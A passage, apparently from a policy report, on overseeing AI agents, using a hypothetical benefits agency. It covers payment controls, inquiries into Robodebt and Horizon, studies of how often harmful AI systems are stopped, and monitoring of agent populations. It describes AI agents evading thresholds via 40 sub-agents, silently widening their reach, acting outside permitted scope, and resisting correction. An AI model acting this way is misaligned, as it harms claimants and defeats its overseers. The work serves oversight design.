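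Zhang and Zhang prove that changes to the agent can't let it exceed the ceiling. The proof assumes that every protected action passes through a monitor that the agent can't alter, that the monitor correctly identifies each action's effects, and that helpers never receive more authority than the original grant allows. The ceiling doesn't restrain the people who set it, so a minister who wants faster payments can raise it to £2,000 by issuing a new grant, regardless of the evidence.

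Reducing the agent's authority can also harm claimants. If a false alarm cuts the agent's limit from £500 to £50 on payment day, staff have thousands of extra payments to approve. An attacker might trigger false alarms to create this backlog, so the agency needs a plan for handling these payments by hand.

### What caps, approvals and holding periods cost

The agency can also slow the agent down or delay its payments. Suppose the agent makes a week's 10,000 payments in one run, which takes 4 hours and 10 minutes at 40 a minute. The table leaves out payments already in a queue that doesn't check them.

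| Control | Payments that can follow a revocation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute credential | Up to 600 | Large exposure after a revocation |
| 1-minute credential | Up to 40 | Frequent renewals, and a stop within a minute if the issuing system fails |
| 15-minute credential and a cap of 10 payments a minute | Up to 150 | The run takes 16 hours and 40 minutes |
| Check on every payment at release | None once the check registers the revocation | Payments stop if the checking system fails |
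| One-day hold, with a check at release | None once the check registers the revocation, and staff can cancel held payments | Some claimants wait an extra day |

A cap on the number of payments limits the damage from any fault, including one that nobody has noticed yet. A cap on value prevents very large errors but does little about thousands of small ones. If the agency sets either cap close to normal demand, a busy week could delay correct payments.

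Requiring an officer's approval can prevent an error before any money moves. Suppose 500 payments a week exceed the £500 approval threshold, each takes an officer three minutes to check, and 2% are wrong. The checks take 25 hours a week. If officers catch 80% of the errors, they stop eight wrong payments, which is about three hours of checking for each one. If the agency lowered the threshold so that half of all payments needed approval, the checks would take 250 hours a week, or the full-time work of about seven officers. Officers who approve thousands of mostly correct payments may also start to approve them without looking.

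Holding payments for a day gives staff time to cancel them instead of trying to recover them later. The agency could avoid delaying regular payments by calculating them a day earlier, but it would then miss any income change a claimant reported on the last day. New claimants who need money urgently would still have to wait.

A hold is useful only if someone checks the payments during it and can act on what they find. The agency could let caseworkers freeze suspicious payments, even if only the director can suspend the agent. A hold doesn't help claimants whom the agent wrongly refused, so an officer should check refusals before the agency sends them.

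### Working software and proposals

Some parts of these designs are already standard. For example, OAuth, a common system for giving one program access to another, uses credentials that can expire and that the issuer can revoke. The more ambitious designs are less developed.

| Design | What exists | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and Li | Permission checks in OpenFGA, tested on synthetic data | Depth limits and group approval, which they only sketch |
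| Zhu and Wang | A local ledger and a separate checker | Use with real banks or other providers |
| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* | Software tested with a simulated broker | Use outside trading, or with real money |
| Zhang and Zhang | A formal model | How often changes make a grant unsafe, and how often the rules suspend it needlessly |
| Armesto and Kolb | Definitions and proposed tests | Whether the envelope improves decisions |
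| Tomašev and colleagues | A proposed framework | Whether its limits work in practice |

The agency could adopt short-lived credentials, payment limits and a check on every payment without waiting for the rest. The fence is harder because the bank or payment provider has to install it. The agency should write the fence, the receipts and a practice run of withdrawing the delegation into its contract with the provider, because the agency will have far less bargaining power once claimants depend on the payments.

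## Studies of institutions that came to depend on automated systems

The benefits agency could install every technical control and still be unable to operate without its AI agent. After five years, it may have few staff who can assess a claim, and its budget may depend on the savings from using the agent. The head of payments could still formally revoke the agent's authority, but claimants would then go unpaid.

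In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of adopters would be unable to switch back after a disaster. Inquiries into failed public systems show how an institution can end up unable to switch back.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency began piloting Robodebt in early 2015, according to Services Australia. The scheme compared the income people had reported each fortnight with tax records to look for overpayments. If the two differed and the person didn't give an explanation that the agency accepted, the system spread the income in the tax record evenly over the period the record covered.

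Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging that income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. The system then treats the person as having hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits, and issues a demand for repayment.

The agency had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement. According to a passage from the later public inquiry, reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the predicted savings depended on moving almost the whole process online and removing compliance officers from it. Bringing officers back to check the debts would therefore have eliminated much of the expected savings.

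The agency raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the agency wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

Ministers and senior officials could have ended the Robodebt scheme at any time. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* reports that it faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept basing debts on averaged income until November 2019. According to The New Daily, the inquiry heard evidence of officials ignoring advice about the scheme's legality. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and the next year the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based on averaging.

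Holding individuals to account took longer. The inquiry referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its investigation, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), more than six years after the averaging stopped. An official deciding whether to speak up in 2017 had little reason to expect consequences for staying quiet.

### Horizon

Britain's Post Office introduced Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches around 2000. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office held the self-employed subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. About 1,000 subpostmasters faced wrongful prosecution, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. At least 13 people are thought to have killed themselves as a result of the scandal, according to Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon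 scandal*.

Sir Wyn Williams, chair of the public inquiry, found that several senior Post Office employees knew the original Horizon system had bugs but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", as quoted in Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025). Each conviction made it harder to admit that the data could be wrong, because doing so would cast doubt on every earlier case that relied on it.

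A subpostmaster who disputed a shortfall also had to challenge accounts kept in Horizon itself. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the people best placed to produce that evidence worked for the Post Office and Fujitsu.

The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions of subpostmasters itself, so it could have stopped them without switching off the Horizon IT system. The government owned the Post Office and could have made it stop. Instead, the subpostmasters had to win a High Court case in 2019, and Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions in 2024. Some victims died before they received compensation, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025).

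The Post Office was still using Horizon when the inquiry published that volume in July 2025. It had spent years trying to build a replacement and had to keep extending Fujitsu's contract in the meantime.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare benefit. When it found an error, even one as small as a missing document, it often demanded the whole year's benefit back. Tens of thousands of parents were affected, and many fell deep into debt.

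From 2013, officials used a risk-scoring algorithm to help choose which applications to check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The size of the demands came from officials' harsh reading of the law, not from the algorithm, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019.

One of the authority's lawyers warned in 2017 that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. The National Ombudsman criticised the same case that year. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

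The court was independent of the tax authority and could have stopped the demands years earlier. External pause authority does little for the people affected if whoever holds it defers to the institution.

### What carries over to AI agents

None of these systems was advanced AI. Robodebt did simple arithmetic, Horizon kept a ledger, and the Dutch algorithm ranked applications. They couldn't plan or argue for being kept in use, so they provide no evidence about how a capable agent would behave when someone tries to withdraw it.

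The officials' behaviour is more likely to recur with AI agents. People with the power to stop each system had received warnings, and they kept it running for reasons that would apply equally to an AI agent. An agent's faults may also be harder to prove. Anyone can check the averaging error in Robodebt with a calculator, yet it persisted through almost three years of public criticism. A claimant who suspected that a language model had misjudged her case would have no such simple way to check.

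Inquiries also examine only systems that went badly wrong. If officials notice a fault and quietly withdraw a system after a month, no inquiry follows. We therefore can't estimate from these three cases how often dependence prevents a withdrawal.

### Whether people lose the skill to take over

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. The tool was on for some examinations and off for others, depending on the date. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after.

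Before they began using the AI tool, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. After they began using it, they found one in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else, such as workload, may explain the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might find fewer adenomas with or without AI. Even with the tool on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before it was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. The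 number of advanced adenomas found per unaided examination hardly changed.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested how doctors perform after an AI tool is taken away. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

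| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that the inexperienced doctors had lost their gain but were no worse than when they started. Three of these doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which makes their results less certain. The experienced doctors showed no significant change, but the uncertainty in their result allows for a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The tool hadn't helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it.

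Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the tool is gone. For the benefits agency, the Polish result is closer to a one-day outage, and the Norwegian result to a permanent withdrawal. But the doctors in both studies kept examining patients throughout, so neither study shows how well a caseworker would assess claims after five years without assessing any.

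People may also pay less attention while a system is running. Budzyń and colleagues cite one experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they used AI during colonoscopy, and another in which doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected computer support. Officers who approve the agent's larger payments could become less careful in the same way. These were early experiments, though. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

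### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the concern about dependence to whole societies. Its argument doesn't require a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any plan by AI systems to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A less visible reason is that these institutions need people's work. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can all refuse to cooperate. If AI does their work, the government loses less when they refuse. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

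Robodebt is a small example of automation removing a human check. A compliance officer who reviewed each case might have noticed an absurd debt and declined to send the notice, but the scheme had removed most of that review to save money.

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why people might not stop this process. A government that keeps humans in charge may fall behind its rivals. Companies that profit from automation can spend the proceeds on lobbying for more of it. People may also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, leaving fewer people able to do that work even before AI has fully replaced them. If these pressures continued for long enough, they argue, people could permanently lose influence over the institutions that keep them alive.

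The paper's argument is a chain of reasoning supported by historical comparisons, and nobody has measured the whole process it describes. When the paper came out, workers' share of US national income had stayed near 60% for over a century, so that figure did not yet show the central change the paper predicts.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues' argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their jobs or their say can organise, sue and vote, and he expects serious conflict long before they lose all influence. Robodebt's victims fought back and recovered money, though only after years of harm. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that opposition works only while governments still need people's cooperation. Past cases can't settle this, because governments have always needed that cooperation.

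### The closing window

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. His answer assumes a plan in which states ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips in monitored data centres, restrict research that would weaken the limit and inspect one another's compliance.

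Barnett lists 15 developments that would undermine this plan. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible.

One of the five is progress in training methods. Each year, the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60, depending on the estimate. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, an equally capable one would need 1,000 after about four years at the slow rate, or just over one year at the fast rate. Governments would then have to find and monitor much smaller groups of chips.

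Another is the creation of a dangerous model. Training a model may take tens of thousands of chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone. Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to intervene before such a model exists.

He lists society's dependence on AI, which would be difficult to reverse, as an obstacle. His plan reduces this obstacle by letting people keep using existing systems, so the benefits agency would keep its agent while training stopped elsewhere. Investors who had paid for data centres expecting better models would still have a reason to resist.

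The argument depends on computing power remaining the main constraint on training, and on rival states accepting inspections of sensitive sites. Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return are. He concludes that governments should act early, for example by tracking chips and requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities.

Barnett's case for acting early is the option-value argument applied to governments. He says the costs would be relatively small but doesn't calculate them. Some would also fall unevenly. For example, he suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and having them rent computing power instead, which would strengthen the largest cloud companies. And if no warning sign will appear in time, a government can't use the absence of one to judge whether it has done too much or too little.

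### When dependence is worth its price

Institutions sometimes replace systems they rely on. Airlines operated without the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months, and the Norwegian clinics stopped using their AI tool with no clear loss of performance.

Dependence can also be worthwhile. In a Danish trial with 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. Suppose that using the tool also lowers doctors' detection rate by 6 points when it is unavailable, as the Polish study suggests. Patients as a group would still benefit if the tool were available for more than about a third of examinations.

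The tool's real gain might be smaller than the trial measured. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors in the unaided groups of such trials may already have lost skill through using AI. If the Danish doctors had lost 6 points, the tool's true gain would be 6.5 points, and it would have to be available about half the time to offset the lost skill, which most hospitals could easily manage.

The benefits agency could make a similar calculation. If the agent pays people in a day instead of six weeks, the agency might accept that its staff would cope badly with a rare outage. But this calculation covers only the times when the system is off, and Robodebt and Horizon caused harm while they were running.

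### Keeping withdrawal possible

An expiry date would force the agency to decide whether to keep the agent, but Robodebt shows how such a decision can become a formality. The scheme began as a pilot and ran under at least four names before late 2019, so officials had several chances to drop averaging and didn't. The agent's authority should therefore end on the expiry date unless someone who didn't launch the agent approves its renewal. That person should be able to see how many decisions claimants have overturned on appeal. This remedy is untested for AI agents in public agencies.

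Expiry dates are better suited to grants of power than to protections for people. Australia's welfare agency used flags to mark vulnerable claimants, and some flags could expire automatically. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that staff remove a flag only after contact with the claimant and evidence that the vulnerability had passed.

Fallback staff are expensive. If an officer needs 30 minutes for a claim, deciding all 10,000 weekly claims by hand takes about 135 full-time officers. The agency could keep 14 officers, enough for a tenth of the claims. If the agent stopped, the backlog would grow by 9,000 claims a week until the agency trained more people. The 14 would so have to start with claimants who had no other income. Their everyday work would also give the agency human decisions to compare with the agent's.

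In the Polish study, doctors' unaided results fell after the AI tool arrived, even though they performed nearly half of their examinations without it. This is a reason to test these officers regularly.

The agency could test the whole arrangement with a withdrawal drill, switching the agent off at one office for two weeks and counting the late payments and wrong decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues' objection to untested stops applies equally to an untested plan for working by hand. The Norwegian trial comes closest to a controlled test of withdrawal, but its tool only advised doctors, and the clinics had planned from the start to remove it. Late payments during a drill can harm claimants, so the first drill should be small.

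The original contract should include exit terms. These could require the supplier to hand over records in a format another system can read, and to keep the agent running at a fixed price while the agency moves to a replacement. The Post Office's experience suggests such terms would not be enough, since an institution also needs a replacement that works. None of the three inquiries tested exit terms.

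These measures do little about officials who defend a past decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording, before each important decision, who supplied the evidence, who objected, who is deciding and whether anyone could still undo the decision. If someone overrides a warning, the public summary would name them. Being named could make an official even more reluctant to admit a mistake, so Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the decision on what was known at the time, not on how it turned out. The agency could also give the power to withdraw the agent to someone who had no part in buying it.

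## Incident data on how often harmful AI systems are stopped

Incident databases cover far more cases than public inquiries, so they can give a rough idea of how often people stop a harmful system. Perez studied the AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit compiles from public reports of harm or near harm involving AI. He found that nothing interrupted the system in 972 of 1,213 incidents (80%).

### The coding method

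Perez began with the database as it stood in May 2026, when it held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He used 80 of them to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then coded the other 1,400. For each incident, both models read the same summary and up to eight reports, and neither saw the other's answers. They answered three questions:

1. Was the AI system central to the harm, or only incidental to it?
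2. What, if anything, stopped the system?
3. Could anyone have stopped it, and if the means did not exist, was the missing piece technical or legal?

The first question removed 187 incidents, leaving 1,213. For the third question, a stop counted as "available" if someone could have pressed a switch or used a legal power, and as "possible but absent" if someone would first have had to build the technology or create the authority.

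Perez wrote the coding rules before the models coded the 1,400 incidents. He decided some disputed cases himself, including those where the models disagreed about an agentic system or a physical harm, and used six written rules to settle others. For the rest, he chose whichever answer was less helpful to his argument, so a disputed stop counted as a stop. He registered this procedure before applying it to all the incidents, but after reviewing the models' disagreements on 200 of them. Registration made it harder for him to pick rules that suited the final result, but less so than if he had registered the procedure before seeing any coding.

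### Who stopped the systems

Of the 241 incidents in which an AI system was stopped, 76 were stopped by a private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product. Government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41. Infrastructure providers, such as platforms and cloud companies, cut off 34 systems. Built-in technical cutoffs accounted for the remaining 32 stops.

These categories are not always clear-cut. Perez counts Robodebt as a court-ordered stop because an Australian court set aside one of its debts, although the government had already stopped raising debts by the same method.

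He judged that the AI system could in principle have been stopped in all 1,213 incidents. It was not stopped in 972 of them. In 340 of those, a way to stop it was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, no way to stop it had been put in place. Legal authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126.

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
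|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic system | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

In one case of missing technology, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry in 2016 and the driver died. The car's cameras could not distinguish the lorry from a bright sky, and nobody had yet built a system that could have recognised the danger and stopped the car in time. Physical harms also include 18 cases in which a chatbot or similar system contributed to harm such as self-injury, so the missing technology was not always better automatic braking.

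An example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists documented its racial bias, but no institution was responsible for suspending it. This classification is debatable because Wisconsin's Supreme Court arguably could have stopped the use of COMPAS when it heard a challenge to the program, but it allowed judges to keep using it, with warnings.

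The table's results conflict for the benefits agency. A wrongly refused claim is an economic harm, and authority was usually missing in those cases, but the agency's AI agent is an agentic system, and those usually lacked technology. The evidence on agentic systems comes mostly from physical machines such as driverless cars and patrolling robots, which Perez counts as agentic along with software agents. Of the 30 technical gaps among agentic systems, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents.

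### Autonomy and the chance of a stop

Systems were more likely to be stopped the more autonomous they were. Non-agentic systems were stopped in 18% of 883 incidents, systems that assist a human decision in 23% of 210, and agentic systems in 32% of 120. The odds of a stop (incidents with a stop divided by incidents without one) were about 2.2 times as high for agentic systems as for non-agentic ones, and about 3.1 times as high among incidents with the same type of harm.

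Perez says the data don't explain this pattern, and that autonomy was among the hardest things to code reliably. Regulation is one possible explanation, since driverless cars operate in public, often under permits that an agency can suspend. The comparison doesn't separate licensed systems from unlicensed ones. A payments agent on an office server doesn't operate in public or under such a permit, so the 32% may be too high for systems like it.

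People also often seem not to use the stops they have. About 38 of the 120 agentic incidents ended in a stop. In 35 of the remaining 82, there was no means of stopping the system, so in the other 47 someone had a stop available and did not use it. This number depends partly on Perez's judgement, because he decided the agentic cases on which the models disagreed. But it suggests that an agency with a working off switch cannot assume that someone will use it.

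Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators' first attempts to correct it. The data end before the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026, so they can't show whether resistance is becoming more common.

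### How reliable the coding is

The models agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some agreement happens by chance. A measure called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The models' kappa was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. The feasibility figure implies that the models would have agreed about 41% of the time by chance, and their actual agreement was only about a third of the way from there to 100%.

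Most of the difficulty was in telling whether a stop was available or absent. For example, if the benefits agency's supplier can switch off the agent but no law can make it do so, one coder may label the stop available while another labels the authority to require it missing. The models' labels differed in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop. This distinction doesn't affect the 80% figure, but it does affect the finding that the means to stop a system were usually missing.

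The finding that legal authority was usually what was missing also depends on how Perez classifies deepfakes and other AI-generated content that spreads through platforms. His rules count these as legal gaps because victims have no right to removal that works across borders. But he also notes that platforms can't reliably screen out such content in advance, which is a technical problem. Both models cited the rule for this content in 249 of the 506 legal gaps. If those 249 were counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%.

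Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez checked 24 cases the models had agreed on and changed the coding in five. He chose hard or important cases, so the error rate across the whole sample is probably lower.

### What could move the 80% figure

The first three rows of the table are results from the study. The other rows are invented examples that show how much the figure could change.

| Change | Share without a stop |
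|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Count only the 677 incidents that both models coded identically | 83% |
| Resolve disputed cases the other way | 86% |
| Count later withdrawals as stops, if a tenth of the 972 incidents had one | 72% |
| Add 300 unreported incidents that someone stopped | 64% |
| Add 1,000 unreported harms that nobody stopped | 89% |

Under the coding rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop. In 2016, a security robot at a California shopping mall hit a small child, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. Perez doesn't count this as a stop, but he does count Uber's suspension of its driverless testing in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Both withdrawals came too late for the victim but may have protected others. Counting withdrawals like the mall's as stops would lower the 80%.

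The effect of unreported incidents is harder to judge. If an engineer notices a fault and switches a system off before it hurts anyone, journalists will rarely hear about it. Adding 731 such cases would bring the share down to 50%. But many harms go unreported too. A claimant who doesn't know that an AI agent misread her bank statement can't report it, so her case won't lead anyone to stop the agent. The database includes some near harms but doesn't label them all, so nobody can use it to work out which effect is larger.

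Some stops may also be missing from the record. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined the same database when it held 962 incidents. Its editors had tagged responses to only 48 incidents, and 97% of the tagged reports were not the official responses the tag was meant for. The database also relies almost entirely on English-language media. If a company withdrew a product quietly, or only a Korean newspaper reported it, a coder would probably record no stop.

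The data also count incidents rather than systems. Richards and colleagues found 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes, each counted separately even though one recall could affect all the cars. In 9.4% of incidents, mostly deepfakes, neither the developer nor the user of the system was known. With an anonymous fake video, there may be no running system to halt. The 80% therefore includes both cases like these and systems that an identifiable organisation could have switched off.

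### Other studies of what follows an incident

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, examined the responses to 1,060 incidents in AIAAIC, another database built from public reports. The product or feature was discontinued in 47 cases (4.4%). In 121 (11.4%), someone removed harmful content or recalled a product. The most common response, in 51% of incidents, was a statement from whoever was responsible for the harm.

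One incident can have several responses, so discontinuations and removals together cover between 11% and 16% of incidents. This is fairly close to the 20% that Perez classes as stopped, but the studies counted different things. Xiao and colleagues include withdrawals after the harm was complete and removals of content that left the system running. They don't count a short suspension as a discontinuation. They also used GPT-4 Turbo to classify responses, and it matched human coders on 87% of judgements. An error rate of 13% is high for measuring something that happened in about 4% of cases.

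Larger samples don't necessarily solve these problems. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) extracted responses to AI failures from 6,893 news articles, with categories that include withdrawing a system, suspending a project and obeying a court order. But it counts articles rather than incidents, and a single incident in the AI Incident Database can have as many as 58 reports, so a famous case carries far more weight than an obscure one.

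*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reviewed 22 reports of AI agents that acted, or tried to act, outside their permitted scope. Of the 17 reports that covered stopping behaviour, 13 (76%) described an agent that continued when it should have stopped. This is close to the 80%, but it measures how often agents failed to stop themselves. The people in charge may still have halted them later.

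### Data for a better estimate

A good estimate would start with a list of systems in use rather than a list of harms. If a government registered every public agency's AI agents at launch and tracked them all, it could count faults, near misses and suspensions, including those that never reached the news. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* finds no widely adopted system for recording AI near misses. The framework in Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* covers events that could have caused harm, so data collected under it would include successful early stops.

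Existing databases can give only a rough idea of how many incidents they miss. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compared incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in AIAAIC, 16 in the AI Incident Database and only six in both. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate animal populations. If the two databases collected incidents independently, the total would be about 20 × 16 / 6 = 53, of which they recorded 30 between them. Both rely on public reports and tend to find the same prominent cases, so the true total is probably higher.

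The records would also need to show timing. For each fault, the benefits agency could log when the first sign appeared, when someone with the power to stop the agent learned of it, when the stop took effect, and how many wrong decisions the agent made in between. This would distinguish a stop that came within minutes from one that came after two months, which a simple count of stops would not.

Bouke shows why an agent's individual attempts matter too. Suppose the agent can't verify a claim through any source it may use. On each attempt, there is a 2% chance that it tries a forbidden source, and half of these tries succeed. The chance of a breach per attempt is therefore 1%. There is also a 4% chance per attempt that it gives up and asks an officer. If these chances stay constant, the probability of a breach within K attempts is:

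0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) × [1 − (1 − 0.05)^K]

This gives 8% for 10 attempts and 18% for 50, with a limit of 20%. If a monitor also halted the agent on 5% of attempts, the limit would fall to 10%. An 8% breach rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. Bouke reviewed 102 safety evaluations of agents, and none included everything needed for this calculation.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers and the organisations that use their systems already hold much of this information. Automated logs alone would not be enough, because *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Laws that require incident reports could fill some of the gaps for regulators, but Perez notes that California, New York and the EU don't provide for publishing individual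 reports. California will publish an anonymised annual summary. If it included how many systems were stopped and how long each stop took, outsiders could start to calculate a rate without learning company secrets.

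## Monitoring populations of AI agents

Most incident records describe one system at a time, but some harm comes from many AI agents whose individual actions look normal. Suppose a fraudster's agent creates 40 smaller agents, spread over several AI providers, and each files a false claim for £450 with the benefits agency, below the £500 approval threshold. The agency loses £18,000, but each provider's log shows an agent filling in a form, and the agency's log shows 40 payments within the rules.

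An agent can also do harm through someone else's agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that the organisation running an agent for users (its deployer) can't see what happens after the agent passes malicious code or instructions to another agent.

Honest mistakes can spread in the same way. Tomašev and colleagues warn that in a long chain of delegation, each agent may carry out any request that doesn't break a fixed rule. Suppose the benefits agent asks a helper to "clear" incomplete claims, meaning to request the missing documents. The helper might tell a third agent to close the claims instead. An agent should therefore check an ambiguous request before passing it on.

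### Wider reach with no visible effect

Some of the most important changes have no immediate effect outside the system. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *AI Space Physics*, describe an agent that installs a connector to a payment service but doesn't use it. A monitor that tracks only payments and messages would record nothing, although the agent could now send money.

Romanchuk and Bondar define a system's reach as the set of sequences of outside actions it could carry out within a fixed number of steps under its current rules. If an agent can take three kinds of outside action in any order, it has 3³ = 27 possible sequences of three actions. Installing a payment connector adds a fourth kind, which raises the number to 4³ = 64, and 37 of those sequences include a payment. The paper therefore requires a decision and a permanent record before the installation takes effect. The same would apply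 to starting a new helper, linking two agents, or changing a rule so that an agent can do more with its existing tools. This requirement is deliberately broad, so it would also cover many harmless changes.

The paper also gives a reason not to rely on working out every agent's internal state. Suppose a log records 10 bits of information at each step, while the number of possible internal states grows by a factor of 2¹¹. After ten steps there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible logs and 2¹¹⁰ possible states, so each log fits about 1,000 different states on average. The proof assumes that the number of possible states grows faster than the number of possible logs, and the result depends on this. Where the assumption holds, it is more practical to control the points at which agents affect the outside world.

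### From a complaint to a shutdown

To act on a suspicious claim, the agency has to know which agent filed it and whom to contact. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently if, for example, an attacker has hijacked one of them. A basic ID would include a unique identifier, the system's documentation, its past incidents, and links to any agents that created the instance or that it created.

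The paper uses scam phone calls to show how investigators could follow these links. In the case of the 40 false claims, the steps might be:

1. The agency requires an ID from any agent that files a claim, and stores the ID with the claim.
2. An officer discovers that one claim is false and reports the ID to that agent's deployer.
3. The deployer finds a link to the agent that created it.
4. Other deployers search for the same link and find the remaining agents.
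5. The original agent's deployer shuts it down, and the police obtain a warrant to learn who was using it.

Without IDs, the agency could still block each agent from the agency's website. But the original agent could move on to another agency, which would have no way to recognise it.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* also describes "identity binding", which links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. The name doesn't have to be public, just as a number plate lets officials find a car's owner without displaying the owner's name. "Oversight layers" let a user or manager intervene in an agent's actions, and incident reporting systems would accept reports from agents as well as people. The agency could benefit from an oversight layer even if nobody else had one, but IDs are useful only if other organisations recognise them.

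The paper also proposes "rollbacks", which void or undo an agent's actions. Chan and colleagues warn that easy rollbacks could make developers and users less careful, because someone else would bear the losses from their mistakes. Charging users an insurance premium or a share of those losses might reduce this problem.

All of this depends on IDs being hard to fake. An attacker might alter an ID in transit, invent one in someone else's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Digital signatures can help, but Chan and colleagues say an ID should probably never be the only evidence against someone, because a forged one could lead investigators to an innocent user.

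### Identity systems by late 2026

Developers can already use some parts of such a system. The World Wide Web Consortium has standardised "decentralised identifiers", which a person or program can create from a cryptographic key without a central registry. SPIFFE, an industry standard, gives identities to programs running in data centres, but it identifies the computer or software container rather than the AI model running inside it.

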